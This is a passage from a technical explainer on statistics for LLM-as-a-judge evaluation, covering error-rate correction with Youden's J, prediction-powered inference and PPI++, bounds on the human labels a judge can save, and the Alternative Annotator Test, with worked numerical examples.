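Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

judged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

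and therefore

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, so the division stretches the gap between two models back to its original size.

Suppose a judge passes 70% of model A's answers and 74% of model B's. People mark a sample of each model's answers and find that the judge passes 95% of the right answers from both. But it rejects 70% of A's wrong answers and only 50% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more plausible.

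| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rate | 70% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| True rate, using each model's own error rates | 61.5% | 53.3% |
| Estimate using pooled error rates | 53.7% | 61.1% |

The corrected score is 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.615 for A and 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.533 for B, so B goes from four points ahead of A to about eight points behind.

In the last row, the evaluator pools the labels from both models, with equally many answers from each. The pooled specificity is 0.59, and B now seems to lead by more than seven points. The evaluator can never detect a wrong order this way, because the formula subtracts the same number from both judged rates and divides both by the same J. The gap grows, but the model with the higher judged rate stays ahead.

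### Sharing one correction between models

Pooling saves labels by letting an evaluator measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using questions from MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives the true accuracy. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. The last row uses a method explained in the next subsection.

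| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error rates from one model, used for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Error rates for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was ahead of Qwen, but the judge scored it well behind. The shared correction more than doubled the error in the estimated gap, and its interval excluded the true gap by a wide margin. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than marking at random. Using separate error rates for each model no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but dividing by a J near zero made the interval too wide to be useful.

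Mathematics is the more worrying case for everyday use. The two values of J were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and the difference between the two values as a check for warning signs, but does not treat good values as proof that sharing is safe. Calculating these values requires labels for every model, which offsets some of the labeling work saved by sharing.

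Even with separate error rates, this correction can waste labels. Take model A in the invented example, and suppose people mark 200 of its answers while the judge marks a practically unlimited number. The corrected score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 for the average of the 200 human marks alone. With a much better judge, whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the corrected score's standard error would fall to 1.7 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the formula with newer methods that, according to Fiedler, use the same labels more efficiently.

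### Adding the average human correction

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't calculate error rates at all. The judge marks a large number of answers, N, and people mark a smaller random sample, n, which the judge marks too. The estimate is

(judge's average on the N answers) + (average of human mark minus judge's mark on the n answers)

If the judge passes 65% of the large set, and the human marks on the sample are on average five points lower than the judge's, the estimate is 60%. As long as the sample is random and comes from the same candidate model, the estimate has no systematic error, however biased the judge is. A bad judge only makes it less precise. Its variance is

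Var(judge's mark) / N + Var(human mark − judge's mark) / n

Judge marks are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term almost zero. The second term is small when the judge and the human usually agree, because most of the differences between their marks are then zero.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. It wrongly rejects 3% of all answers and wrongly accepts 8%, so the variance of the difference between its labels and the human labels is 0.11 − 0.05², or 0.1075. The variance of the human labels alone is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. With 10,000 judged answers and 200 human-labelled ones, the standard error of the corrected score is 2.4 percentage points. Using only human labels would take about 430 of them to reach the same precision, so the judge saves about 230 labels.

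When the judge is poor, plain prediction-powered inference can be less precise than the human marks alone. An improved version, PPI++, prevents this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

(human average on the n answers) + λ × (judge's average on the N answers − judge's average on the n answers)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The software picks the λ that gives the smallest variance, which is close to zero for a judge with a J near zero. In the example, the best λ is about 0.78, and the 200 labels then give the same precision as about 480 labels without the judge. Choosing λ this way explains why PPI++ stayed usable in Fiedler's biology test, although even its interval just missed the true lead.

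Judges save fewer human labels when the task is to predict human preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of the human votes in about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If each side wins half the comparisons, 100 human votes combined with verdicts from a judge that agrees this often give an estimate at most as precise as 116 human votes alone. The paper therefore trains a second program to predict where the judge and people will agree, and uses the judge's verdicts only in those comparisons.

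These formulas also assume that the evaluator picks the comparisons in advance. Many ranking systems instead use the votes so far to choose which two models to compare next, since closely matched pairs need more votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to such systems.

### At most half the labels

The possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the human's and the judge's marks. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, proves that no unbiased method can make a random sample of labels worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) times its size, even with unlimited judge marks. In the example above, ρ² is 0.59, so the limit is about 2.5.

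The paper's main result is that this limit is at most two when the share of answers on which the judge agrees with people is no larger than the share the candidate gets right. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

For example, suppose a candidate gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the judge also makes 10 errors. If the judge catches all 10 wrong answers, its errors must all be rejections of right answers, so it fails 20 answers, half of them right. If it catches only six, its errors are four misses and six rejections of right answers, so it fails 12, again half of them right. However the errors are divided, a "fail" verdict is correct only half the time. When the judge catches all 10, combining its scores with 100 human labels gives as precise an estimate as 180 human labels alone.

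High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will save many human labels. The judge in the earlier example agreed with people on 89% of the answers from a model that was right 60% of the time. Suppose another judge, with a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.53, also reaches 89%, but on a model that is right 90% of the time. With this judge's scores, 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as at most 246 labels would give alone, compared with 492 for the weaker model. As in the first section's example, high agreement means little when most answers are right.

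The proof assumes that people mark each answer either right or wrong, and that the judge agrees with them at least half the time. It also assumes that the evaluator draws the labelled answers at random and uses the judge as a black box, without modelling which questions it is more likely to get wrong. For PPI++, the limit also holds if the judge returns a probability instead of a verdict, under a similar condition on its accuracy.

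In tests on MMLU, where the judge's own answer served as the key, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge that returned probabilities gained slightly more, with a factor just above two on Llama 3 70B. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench answers, the factor approached two for some models but never reached it. Earlier studies that used prediction-powered inference rarely gained more than 50%.

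Evaluators can exceed the limit when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many errors as the candidate, the maximum rises from two to four. A judge with a reliable reference answer may do better still, but the reference itself costs money to produce. Evaluators can also label the questions where the judge is least certain instead of choosing questions at random. Dorner and colleagues tested a related approach, which samples separately from different groups of questions, and found that it seldom more than doubled the value of the labels for the strongest models.

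### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Some evaluators want a yes-or-no answer to whether they can use an LLM in place of a human rater. Agreement figures don't provide one, because nobody has established how high a kappa is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ask whether the LLM matches a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does. At least three people and the LLM mark the same 50 to 100 items. The test then has these steps:

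1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate how well that person's mark matches the marks of the remaining people, and do the same for the LLM.
2. Count the share of items on which the LLM matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human marks cost more. Use a t-test to check whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than what remains.
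4. Repeat this for every person, and adjust the results for the number of tests so that chance successes don't add up.
5. Calculate the share of people the LLM has beaten. If it is at least one half, the LLM passes.

In this invented example, three people have marked 100 items and ε is 0.2:

| Person left out | LLM matches better | Person matches better | Equal | LLM's share | Person's share | p-value |
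|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 20 | 65 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Ben | 18 | 16 | 66 | 0.84 | 0.82 | below 0.001 |
| Cleo | 10 | 28 | 62 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The results for Ana and Ben remain significant after the adjustment, so the LLM beats two of the three people and passes. But Ana matched the other raters better on more items than the LLM did, so the LLM beat her only because of the allowance. Passing therefore means that the LLM isn't much worse than most of the raters, and how much worse it may be depends on ε. Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing judges by the average of the LLM's shares, here 0.79, which doesn't depend on ε.

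They ran the test on ten datasets with six LLMs and four prompting methods. On nine datasets, at least one combination of LLM and prompting method passed. This criterion is generous because up to 24 combinations were tried on each dataset. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, but having the model reason step by step or combining several outputs did not bring similar gains.

The result also depends on who is in the group, as the two sets of SummEval raters showed. Since the test treats all items alike, it can't detect a judge that favours one candidate model, so an evaluator who wants to compare models would still need labels for each of them.

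The original test requires the same people to have marked every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and a few human marks for each, then replaces one of the marks with the LLM's. The LLM passes if the mixed groups agree with each other about as well as the all-human groups do, within a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, LLMs passed in about half of the setups, and the outcome depended mainly on the task.
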